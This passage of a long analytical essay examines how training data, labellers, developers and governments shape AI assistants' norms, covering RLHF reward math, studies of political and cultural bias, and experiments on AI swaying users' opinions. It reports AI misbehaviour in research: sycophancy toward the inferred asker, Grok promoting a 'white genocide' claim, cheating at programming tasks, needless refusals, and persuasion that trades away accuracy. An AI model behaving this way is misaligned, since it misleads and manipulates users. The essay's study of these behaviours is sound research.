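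The distinction between spontaneous and normative grammar also doesn't match the distinction between pretraining and labelling. Ives argues that spontaneous grammars are what remains of earlier normative ones. Similarly, teachers, editors and forum moderators had corrected much of the text in a corpus before any model learned from it. Most of them were ordinary people, and Donoghue, in *Beyond hegemony*, values the concept of hegemony because it covers how ordinary people, as well as elites, pass on a standard.

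### From votes to a reward

Labels become a standard when a developer fits a single scale to them. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things that people have compared in pairs. It gives each answer a score, *r*, called its reward. It then assumes that the chance of a labeller preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

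*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

This is a logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Solving for the difference gives

*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)).

Suppose labellers compare two draft messages for the woman who won't be moving home. Draft A puts her own life first, and draft B her duty to her parents. If 60% of the labellers prefer A, the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

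The developer then trains the assistant to produce answers with high rewards, but subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the version that existed before this stage. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. For a request *x* and an answer *y*, the assistant that does best on this combined target has the probabilities

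π(*y*|*x*) = π_ref(*y*|*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*,*y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*),

where π_ref is the reference model and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. When we compare just two answers, *Z* cancels out:

new odds of A over B = old odds × (labellers' odds)^(1/β).

If the reference model writes A and B equally often, the old odds are 1 to 1. With β = 1, the new odds are 1.5 to 1, so the assistant writes A 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the new odds are 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1, so it writes A 98% of the time.

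| Labellers who prefer A | A's share, β = 1 | A's share, β = 0.5 | A's share, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | over 99.9% |

The exponent 1/β changes labellers' odds in the same way that the temperature setting changed shares of the corpus. The result also depends on how often the reference model already gives each answer. Suppose it puts duty first only one time in ten, but 60% of labellers prefer that answer. With β = 1, the answer's share rises from 10% to 14%, and with β = 0.1 it rises to 87%. The same labels can therefore leave a norm from the corpus almost intact or overturn it, depending on β, which the developer chooses and labellers don't see.

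### What a single score leaves out

A reward gap of 0.41 can come from very different groups of labellers. Every labeller might be unsure and choose A six times out of ten, or six in ten might be sure that her own life comes first and the other four equally sure that she should go home. The six might live in London and the four in Lahore. The labels also don't record whether the six had a mild preference and the four were appalled.

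*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the method as converting "noisy human preference data into a latent utility function". "Noisy" is a fair description of labels from people who misread an answer or got tired, but not of disagreement about what daughters owe their parents, because no single true score lies behind those choices. Even β = 1, which preserves the split, doesn't help the four in ten very much, because the assistant would give each user draft A 60% of the time, whichever draft that user would have preferred.

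Real training departs from the formula in several ways. Developers seldom know what share of people prefer an answer, because they seldom ask more than one person. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that two well-known public datasets have one labeller per prompt. If that labeller chooses A, A's share is 100%, and the formula gives an infinite reward gap. The gap stays finite in practice because the reward model learns from many similar prompts and training stops early. By then, the reward model has mixed opinions about family duty with opinions about length, tone and layout. The formula also describes the best possible solution, which training may never reach.

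Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, measured how closely trained models match the shares of opinion in their training data. They took survey questions on which the majority answers of two American groups differ, such as Democrats and Republicans, and built training sets in which one group's answers made up from 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of 10%. They then used several methods to train three models of seven or eight billion parameters on these sets. On the questions covered in training, every method exaggerated the share of the group that had supplied most of the examples. Even plain fine-tuning on examples did this, although its penalty, like that of pretraining, is lowest when a model matches the shares in its data.

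The exaggeration was weakest when training ended with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's own answers to the same question. When nearly all of those answers agree, GRPO changes the model very little. Letting the models reason before answering removed most of the exaggeration, though they still favoured the majority's view in proportion to its share.

### Who labels

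For InstructGPT (2022), the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and compare answers. Public datasets have since drawn on more people. Zhang and colleagues compare their own dataset, Community Alignment, with Anthropic's HH-RLHF and with PRISM, for which researchers asked people in many countries to discuss values with chatbots.

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
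|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Labellers | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Shows which labeller chose what | No | Yes | Yes |

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether a disagreement in HH-RLHF reflects differences between individuals or between countries. Community Alignment has at least ten labellers for each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how labellers split on a single prompt.

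Models now produce much of the preference data. According to *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, earlier models either write the answers to be compared or rank them. A constitution that a model uses to rank answers is the closest counterpart to Gramsci's written grammar, because in both cases the writers choose one standard for everyone.

A constitution may list a value that few preference labels cover. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) searched public preference data for pairs of answers that differed clearly on each value in a constitution. It found enough pairs, 4,000 per value, for 49 values and dropped the rest. A developer who adopted the whole constitution but trained only on public labels would hardly teach the model some of its values.

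### Changing the labellers

Zhang and colleagues found that different labellers often can't produce a different assistant, even if their labels carry their norms, because they can only choose among the answers they see.

The researchers first measured how far people differ. The polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose one of four answers to each. The researchers had selected three of the four answers to differ on one of several dimensions of values. Two of these dimensions come from the World Values Survey: religious and traditional values against secular ones, and physical and economic security against self-expression, which includes personal autonomy. In every country, people's choices spread widely across both.

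The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests in English. Nearly all the answers fell on the secular, self-expressive side, and they matched only 41% of people's preference scores. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional values. The comparison is rough, because people chose among prepared answers while GPT-4o judged what the models wrote. But only a very inaccurate judge would produce such a lopsided result, and GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' own classification 80% to 91% of the time.

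In the next experiment, GPT-4o acted as a labeller with a single fixed value, picking the answer to each PRISM prompt that was closest to, for instance, traditional values. Models trained on these labels expressed the chosen value scarcely more than before, even though PRISM's answers came from 21 different models and should have offered some choice. The researchers then replaced those answers with sets from one model, which they had asked for "four responses that represent diverse values". After this change, the fine-tuned models expressed the chosen value more than their originals did in about 70% to 90% of comparisons.

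The exact rates are uncertain because the same GPT-4o judge did both the labelling and the grading, but it did so in both conditions, which differed only in the answers on offer. On average, 15% of ordinary sets of four answers contained a traditional one, compared with 60% of the diverse sets.

Suppose every draft message to the parents puts the daughter's own life first. A labeller in Lahore who thinks the daughter should go home can only pick the most respectful draft, and her label counts in favour of a draft whose main assumption she rejects. Labellers could therefore all choose the same draft without consenting to its norm.

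### Which stage sets a model's values

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked when models take up positions on disputed topics. They fine-tuned four pretrained models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with three to eight billion parameters, first on example answers and then on preference labels, and saved copies along the way. Each copy answered 550 questions five times each, on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic, and two of the researchers agreed with it on 92% of a sample.

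Fine-tuning on examples changed the models quickly. The team compared two popular sets of examples, WildChat, which contains ChatGPT conversations, and Alpaca, which contains tasks and answers written by a model. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama's probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first 9% of training. Alpaca left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support by 15 points. The examples had the same leanings, with about 72% of a WildChat sample neutral and 67% of an Alpaca sample supportive. Both sets exist mainly to teach models to follow instructions, rather than to give them views on immigration.

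Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on two public preference datasets, using three methods. PPO uses a separate reward model and a penalty for diverging from the reference model. DPO has no reward model and trains the assistant directly on pairs of answers. SimPO is a simpler variant of DPO that needs no reference model. They concluded that preference training caused "minimal to no value drift".

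That claim is too strong for some of the paper's own figures. On one of the datasets, DPO changed stances by at most 13 points on the three tabulated topics. But SimPO raised support by 18 points on immigration and 27 on climate change, and PPO raised it by 20 on climate change. These shifts are smaller than the largest ones from fine-tuning, but they aren't negligible.

The researchers attribute the generally small changes to the datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually take the same position. The answers differ in length, tone or style, so the labels contain little information about values. To test this explanation, they had another model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one for and one against a position, and always labelled the same side as preferred.

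The results now depended on the method. When the preferred answers supported immigration, DPO raised support by 53 points and SimPO by 15. When they opposed it, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition. PPO shifted support by no more than two points in either direction, which the researchers attribute to its penalty. With a smaller β, PPO moved the model further, as the formula implies. The researchers report that a smaller β had the opposite effect with DPO, keeping the model closer to its starting point. The formula doesn't predict this, perhaps because training ended well short of the optimum it describes.

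So preference training can change a model's values, but little in the public label data would make it do so. Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning on examples also has the larger effect in two commercial models. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), a team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only the fine-tuning on examples. The results closely matched those of the finished products on tests of unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating at programming tasks. The team warns against assuming the same of other companies' models. Findings about safe behaviour also may not apply to views on family or immigration.

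Liu and colleagues tested how easily later training can undo a political leaning. They gave Llama models leanings from strongly Republican to strongly Democratic, then trained them again. A second round of fine-tuning on a roughly even mix of examples brought every model back to the middle. DPO on an even mix left the models close to their initial leanings, and a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of opposing answers to return to the middle. After some training sequences that included GRPO, no mix restored the balance.

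Early training also affected how firmly a model held its final position. When prompted to ignore earlier instructions and pick the other party's answer, models that had favoured Democratic answers from the first stage switched on 14% of questions, compared with 39% for models that had started neutral and only later come to favour Democratic answers.

Fine-tuning data can itself carry the influence of preference labels. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already trained on human preferences, and Bhatia and colleagues think that this model's tendency to give carefully neutral answers explains WildChat's effect. The influence can be even harder to see. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite leanings answer ordinary test questions, including school mathematics problems, and trained smaller models on the answers. In every combination they tried, the smaller model picked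 up some of the larger model's leaning on political, educational or religious questions. A labeller's choice may therefore affect models whose developers never used her labels.

### What reward models inherit

A reward model begins as a language model, so it has already been trained on a corpus before it is trained on preference labels. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They gave each model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the reward for every token in its vocabulary. In earlier work on two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same labels, the one built on Gemma gave its highest rewards to versions of "Love", and the one built on Llama to versions of "Freedom".

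Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", lower. The researchers found the same difference in the pretrained models they were built on.

The researchers also rearranged the formula for the optimal assistant to find the reward, which equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, plus a constant. One can therefore treat the difference between any two models as if a reward had produced it. When the researchers did this for 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models, weighting the scores to ignore words that neither model would use, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama favoured "Freedom" over "Love" in every pair. The gap generally grew with model size.

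Finally, they trained their own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using identical labels and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed open. Offsetting it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. For models built on Alibaba's Qwen, even 100,000 didn't close the gap. Another team's reward models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team used a method that may preserve such differences.

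The daughter's question is close to a choice between freedom and family. The same labellers, making the same choices, might produce an assistant that leans towards one or the other depending on which model the developer started from. But one-word answers are very different from advice, and nobody has shown that these reward models would rank the two draft messages differently.

### Labels as a channel for norms

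Who the labellers are is weak evidence by itself that an assistant took its norms from them, though critics often cite it. If both answers in a pair assume the same norm, labellers can't introduce or remove it by choosing between them, however narrow or varied the group is. Critics also need to show that some pairs differed over the norm, that labellers consistently favoured one side, and that the assistant changed after training on those choices.

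The companies may have such evidence. They don't publish most of their labels, which could contrast values far more sharply than the public datasets do, especially where a model ranks answers by a constitution. With a small β, even a modest majority of labels favouring one value could determine nearly every answer. The public experiments are therefore a reason not to assume that labels are the main way commercial assistants acquire their norms, but they can't show that labels matter little.

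Example answers deserve at least as much attention as preference labels. Gramsci wrote that a normative grammar presents one "exemplary phase" of a language as the only one worthy of becoming the common language. Example answers work in much the same way, since each gives the model one good reply and no alternatives. Someone investigating the advice to the daughter would do well to read the examples about parents and children before asking where the labellers live.

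## Whose norms are dominant: web authors, labellers, developers or states

Finding the example answers that taught an assistant to put the daughter's independence first would not show whose norm this was. Hegemony requires a group that leads others and gains from their agreement. The obvious candidates are the web's educated, mostly Western authors, the labellers, the developers and their owners, and governments.

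### The people who wrote the web

Early studies of cultural skew suggested that web authors' norms were dominant. In *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), Johnson, Panai and colleagues gave GPT-3 texts from several countries, including texts expressing values that most Americans don't share. GPT-3 sometimes changed those values in its output to be closer to what most Americans report in the World Values Survey. More than 93% of its training data was in English, followed by French at 1.8%.

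*Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* measured how strongly OpenAI's models favour the culture of English-speaking countries by asking them, in eleven languages, to list ten public holidays, ten songs, ten heroes and so on. In English, about seven of ChatGPT's ten answers belonged to that culture. In the other languages, an average of only 1.4 answers belonged to the culture of the language used, and the Chinese and Arabic lists of holidays both included Thanksgiving. The paper also used a survey question on whether it is more important for a child to learn obedience than independence. The reference answer for Arabic speakers was neutral, but ChatGPT disagreed when asked in Arabic and strongly disagreed when asked in Chinese and English.

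The amount of English on the web can't be the whole explanation, because newer models did worse. The average score in other languages fell from 3.1 for an older GPT model to 1.4 for ChatGPT and 1.2 for GPT-4. The researchers suspect that safety training, which was mostly in English, caused the drop. If they are right, OpenAI's staff and labellers added to a skew that web authors had started.

These models are old, but the 21 that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2025 still gave mostly secular, self-expressive answers. Zuckerman quotes his colleague Mohamed Atari's finding that models also describe the "average human" as more WEIRD than most people are. On some subjects, however, other text has more influence. Current models describe China's leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English, so the dominant norm depends on both the question and the language.

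Web authors probably supplied many of an assistant's norms, but the case that they lead other groups is weak. They have no common programme, and it is hard to see what they gain. Most were not paid for the use of their writing, and a blogger or newspaper may lose a reader when an assistant answers a question. Many resemble Gramsci's traditional intellectuals, who can help to organise consent for a leading class without belonging to it, so their prominence in the corpus doesn't rule out the possibility that another group is dominant.

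### Labellers and developers

Labellers have an even weaker claim to be the leading group, since most follow a developer's instructions. When a model does the labelling, its norms come from whoever trained it and wrote its principles. In both cases, the developers are the next candidate to consider.

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* compared models from different developers without asking for their opinions. The researchers had nineteen models describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as Edward Snowden, in the six official languages of the United Nations. They then gave each model its own description in a new conversation and had it judge what the writer thought of the person. American models' English descriptions were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models' Chinese descriptions were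 more favourable to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders.

Models from developers in the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable to people associated with equality and the environment, and xAI's Grok to people associated with national sovereignty. Meta's models were closer to Gemini, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's were closer to Grok. In China, Alibaba's model had a more international outlook than Baidu's. But the researchers did not measure any creator's ideology, and they say they did not try to identify the causes of the differences, so their evidence does not fully support the paper's title.

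Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, looked for the stage of training at which such differences arise. They compared seven open models, three Western and four Chinese, before and after post-training, which is all the training that follows pretraining. The models read about clashes between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft, and chose which country had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven were close to neutral before post-training. Afterwards, all three Western models had moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models had moved towards it. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 moved furthest, from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

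Only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China, though, and if each model had moved at random, a split at least this lopsided would have occurred one time in eight. Bladon and Bent also concede that the models may have had preferences before post-training that a forced choice doesn't bring out, so their result is compatible with the experiment in which Chinese state news changed Llama's answers. It also can't separate the influence of labellers, company staff and governments, all of which can act during post-training. The four Chinese companies answer to the same government, yet three of their models finished near neutral or slightly against China, so government pressure alone doesn't explain Qwen's pro-China leaning.

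Two smaller studies also found national differences. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) found that models favoured particular countries' accounts of disputed historical events, and that prompting them to be unbiased had little effect. In *Monitoring Historical Cultural Hacking in Large Language Models*, Celli and Samal had six models fill in a table of world history since 1600. The Chinese models more often attributed the power of elites to force, and the American ones to wealth. Each model filled in the table only once, so this result is preliminary.

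### The left lean and the case of Grok

American politics is the hardest case for the theory. Many studies place AI assistants to the left of the average American voter. If assistants spread the outlook of a ruling group, one might expect those made by some of the world's richest companies to favour low taxes and light regulation.

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put 1,540 questions from American opinion polls to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model was closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57% to 63% of the questions, and on 75% to 82% of those that divided the parties most. Other methods give similar results to political questionnaires, which have well-known flaws. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) cites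 a Stanford study in which more than 10,000 people from both parties saw all 24 models as leaning liberal. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites another study in which models wrote more like Democratic members of Congress than Republican ones.

Zuckerman describes how Grok, which Elon Musk owns, named misinformation as humanity's most pressing problem until Musk objected, after which it named low fertility rates. In May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions by claiming that there was a "white genocide" in South Africa, which it said it was "instructed to accept as real". *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that when xAI launched Grok 4 that July, the model searched for Musk's posts before giving its opinion on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. When asked for its surname, it replied "Hitler". Yet *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces its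 system prompt, which told it to pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" when users tried to force a partisan answer.

Zuckerman thought these clumsy interventions showed that even the world's richest man couldn't train web authors' values out of a model. He cited Manny Rayner's preprint "How Woke is Grok?". *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite "anti-woke" branding* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Rayner gave Grok 4 and four competitors ten statements in five opposing pairs. In one pair, the first statement was that the Earth is 6,000 years old and the second that it is about 4.5 billion years old. Each model had to argue that each statement was true or false, or decline to do either. All five reached the same verdict on nine of the ten. Grok agreed with the others that human emissions are warming the climate and that Donald Trump is a "chronic liar".

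This comparison is weak evidence about norms. Most of the statements concerned facts. A conservative geologist, for example, would agree with Grok about the age of the Earth. Each model was also prompted to act as an "evidence-focused assistant". Rayner conceded that the title was not well chosen, because the test measured something closer to liberalism than to being woke.

Musk has since had more success. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, tested six models before Sweden's election in September 2026. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as an essay or a press release, and had another model classify which side each text took. Human coders had not yet finished their checks. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles, and ChatGPT mostly wrote balanced texts. Grok 4.3 differed from the other models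 on migration, crime and gender. The table shows average positions on a scale from −2 (entirely against a proposal) to 2 (entirely in favour).

| Proposal | Grok 4.3 | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Make health and education staff report undocumented migrants | 1.22 | −0.03 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | 0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | 1.92 | 0.79 |

The other five models tended to support both a third legal gender and the repeal of the existing reform, two positions a liberal would not usually hold together. They probably wrote in favour of whatever proposal the prompt contained. Grok did this too on many subjects, but on gender it opposed the liberal proposal and supported the conservative one. The study is therefore better evidence that Grok has become conservative on some issues than that its competitors are liberal. The Social Democrats were numerically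 the closest party to all six models, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant.

Bruinsma and colleagues reached the models through a service for programmers, which probably bypassed the consumer apps' system prompts. If so, xAI changed Grok's politics in training rather than through a system prompt. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) also found that Grok 4.3 complied more readily than a small GPT-5.4 model with pro-Israel prompts, and less readily with pro-Palestinian ones. A determined owner can evidently move a model some way from the outlook of the web, so Zuckerman's argument from Grok's resistance to change now looks much weaker than it did in 2025.

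### Three explanations of the left lean

Zuckerman's explanation is that the leading group is the journalists, academics, bloggers and Wikipedia editors who wrote much of the corpus, rather than the owners. Many of these writers are left of centre. The corpus study by Ceron and colleagues partly supports this, since Olmo 3 leaned left on most issues after its initial training. But later training strengthened the lean, and Olmo 3's developers could have chosen to reduce it.

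A second explanation is that liberal norms suit the owners. AI companies sell to educated office workers in many countries and recruit staff from the same class. Tolerance and personal choice offend few of these people and cost the company nothing. Gramsci thought a leading group could concede a great deal as long as its economic position was safe. A New York Times test of Grok, summarised in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025), partly fits this explanation. By July 2025, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. But Musk had complained about those same social views, and by 2026 Grok had moved right on gender too.

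Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment suggests a simpler way the lean could suit owners. When the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share of answers closer to Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43% on the 500 most partisan questions. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat changed the answers far less. When asked who was likely to be putting such questions, the models usually named a researcher, pollster or academic, and 75% of the time they predicted that this person would want the Democratic answer. The left lean may therefore partly reflect a guess about who is asking. A company profits from an assistant that agrees with its customers, whatever their politics, but such an assistant doesn't lead them towards the company's own politics.

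The remaining explanation is that models' outputs reflect the evidence. Hagendorff's *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that any model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left. An honest model's answers match the scientific consensus on climate change and vaccines, which the far right more often rejects. The paper cites research in which training models to be more truthful also moved them left. Hvylya's *Musk tried to build an anti-woke AI* describes similar evidence from a study of Grok. Grok's verdicts on posts roughly matched those of professional fact-checkers when it could search the web, and it labelled Republicans' posts as misinformation more often.

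The argument from honesty is reasonable for factual questions, but the argument from harmlessness depends on a choice of values. Hagendorff acknowledges that developers' principles emphasise harm and fairness and leave out loyalty, authority and sanctity, which conservatives tend to value more. No evidence could show that this list is the correct one, or that a daughter's independence comes before her parents' care. Grok 4.3 also casts doubt on the word "inevitability". Hagendorff could reply that a conservative model isn't properly aligned, but that would make his claim true by definition.

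The three explanations predict different results in tests that researchers could run.

| Test | Web authors lead | The norms suit the owners | Models follow the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the lean before and after post-training | Most of it is there before. | Post-training adjusts it to suit the company. | Training for accuracy increases it. |
| Ask about unions, taxes on large fortunes and the regulation of AI | Models lean as far left as on social issues. | The lean shrinks or reverses. | Answers follow the research, whichever side it helps. |
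| Ask questions of value that no fact could settle | The lean remains. | It remains where it costs the owners little. | It disappears. |

Questions about unions, taxes and regulation would be the most informative, because that is where owners' interests conflict most directly with liberal writers' views. A researcher would need to ask them without revealing the asker's politics, and to compare companies whose owners want different things. The explanations can also all be partly true. The evidence could account for answers on vaccines, the corpus for answers on family life, and the owners' interests for answers on tax.

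### Orders from governments

Governments can influence a model's norms through regulation as well as through the corpus. Since August 2023, China's interim measures on generative AI have required services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and have banned content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment.

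Celli and Samal cite research in which Chinese models often followed censorship guidelines when prompted in simplified Chinese characters, which mainland China uses, but not in the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Companies may have trained their models to follow the guidelines mainly for mainland users, or the models may have learned from different writers in each script. Others can undo such training, at least when a company publishes its model. The American company Perplexity, for example, modified DeepSeek's R1 to remove the censorship.

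In July 2025, President Trump signed an order against "woke AI", requiring US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogmas that models should not promote. It applies only to government purchases, so a company can still sell a different model to everyone else, though selling a single model may be cheaper.

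The government has since been writing such requirements into its purchasing rules. In August 2026, several technology companies, Nvidia and Microsoft among them, objected to parts of a draft contract clause, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, issued the clause on 1 October without waiting for formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on 19 October with some of the changes industry had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Later that month, the Pentagon issued its own guidance on applying the two principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

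These measures are closer to coercion than to consent, though the American ones are much milder than the Chinese. A company may disagree with a norm and comply only to keep its licence or contract. The need for an order also suggests that the norm isn't yet common sense, since no government has to order companies to make their assistants condemn slavery. The American companies did win concessions, which looks more like the bargaining within one of Gramsci's alliances. But hegemony depends on the consent of the people who will use the assistants, and they had little part in that bargaining.

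Orders could still help produce consent later, if users come to regard a compliant assistant as neutral. Trump's order, xAI's system prompt and Hagendorff's article all appeal to truth, but they disagree about what a truthful assistant would say. Kirk and colleagues say that rivals can all support "alignment" until someone has to define it, and much the same applies to "truth-seeking" here. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* cites Gramsci for the view that neutrality is never free of ideology, and warns that rules enforcing neutrality are open to political abuse. It suggests that governments instead require openness about design choices and prevent a few companies from dominating the market.

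### Who leads and who gains

At least for the assistants most people in the West use, no single group both leads society and benefits from the assistants' norms in the way Gramsci's theory requires. The Chinese Communist Party comes closest of any group, because it leads a society and would benefit if people accepted its account of China, but inside China it relies heavily on force.

Among the Western candidates, the owners have the best claim to being the dominant group. They decide how to train the assistant, they profit from its use, and Musk has shown that an owner can change its politics. But they profit when people pay for the product, whether or not those people adopt its norms. To show hegemony, a critic would have to identify a norm whose acceptance protects the owners' position, such as the belief that governments shouldn't regulate AI, and then find the owners' assistants presenting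 it as obvious.

An alliance is more plausible than any single group. Owners, their professional staff, the writers whose work fills the corpus and the educated customers who pay for subscriptions may share enough of an outlook to form a historic bloc led by the owners. Liberal social norms would then help hold the alliance together, even if some owners dislike them. This would explain why assistants can be liberal about family life without threatening anyone's wealth. It remains a hypothesis, because nobody has shown that the owners lead the rest of the alliance in anything beyond business. For now, it is fair to call the norms in Western assistants "dominant", but there is not enough evidence to call them "hegemonic".

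## Consent: whether users come to share an assistant's norms

A norm can dominate an assistant's answers without any user adopting it. Gramsci's theory requires people outside the leading group to consent, and several kinds of behaviour can look like consent. Suppose the woman who won't be moving home sends her parents the message the assistant drafted. She may have used the assistant as a tool because she finds such letters hard to write. She may have complied with its advice and left out an apology she wanted to make. She may believe the advice and think an apology would only start an argument. Or she may have adopted the norm as her own, and a year later tell a friend in the same position that her own life comes first, without remembering where she got the idea.

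Her parents receive the same message in every case, so to tell the cases apart, a researcher has to ask her what she thinks afterwards, check later whether she still thinks it, and find out whether she applies it when no assistant is involved. Most experiments have only asked people what they think afterwards.

### Writing with a biased assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment that asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the rest saw suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to favour one side. People with a positive assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and a critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction.

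A later survey asked for the participants' own opinions. Of those who had written with the positive assistant, 45% said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. What people wrote shifted by about 0.5 standard deviations, while the opinions they reported shifted by about 0.2, so some of the change in the writing was probably compliance.

Few participants noticed the slant. Even among those who disagreed with the assistant, only 30% found its suggestions unbalanced. The slant affected participants' first sentences as much as their last, which suggests that the assistant did not gradually convince them by argument. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people, in which attitudes also shifted after people wrote with biased autocomplete.

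*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this happens. When writers see suggestions on the screen, they search their own memories less and spend their effort judging and extending the suggested ideas. A daughter facing a blank page might remember that her mother nursed her grandmother. If the assistant has already suggested a sentence on being clear about her limits, she only has to decide whether to keep it.

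These researchers deliberately biased their assistants, but Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, used GPT-4o without altering its cultural leanings. They had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and then write an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half received autocomplete suggestions. The first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

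A simple classifier correctly identified the writer's country for 90.6% of essays written unaided, but only 83.5% of those written with suggestions. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%. One Indian writing unaided about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi, while another, writing with suggestions, described sweets, gifts and "joyous celebrations".

The participants' choice of subject changed much less. Three of the 24 Indians who wrote without suggestions chose Christmas as their favourite festival, as did five of the 36 who wrote with them. The share who picked an Indian public figure fell from 54% to 44%, but the groups were too small for this to mean much. The suggestions clearly altered how people described their lives, but the essays don't show whether the writers came to see their lives differently.

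### Conversations meant to persuade

Conversations can change people's decisions as well as their wording. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 American Democrats and Republicans talk to a version of GPT-3.5 with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or neither. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. After talking to the conservative model, Democrats cut education's share by an average of 5.7 points and raised veterans' services' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model cut public safety's share by an average of 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0.

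In the other task, participants learned about obscure subjects, such as an American wildlife law from 1900. On subjects that liberals usually support, the model without a slant moved members of both parties in a liberal direction. This may be the closest any of these experiments came to showing an unmarked norm influencing users. But everyone in the experiment talked to a model, so the shift could equally have happened because people who learn about a wildlife law tend to support it.

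In the largest studies, researchers instruct the AI to persuade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The most effective instruction was to give people facts and evidence, and models became more persuasive as they made more checkable claims. The methods that made models more persuasive also reduced their accuracy.

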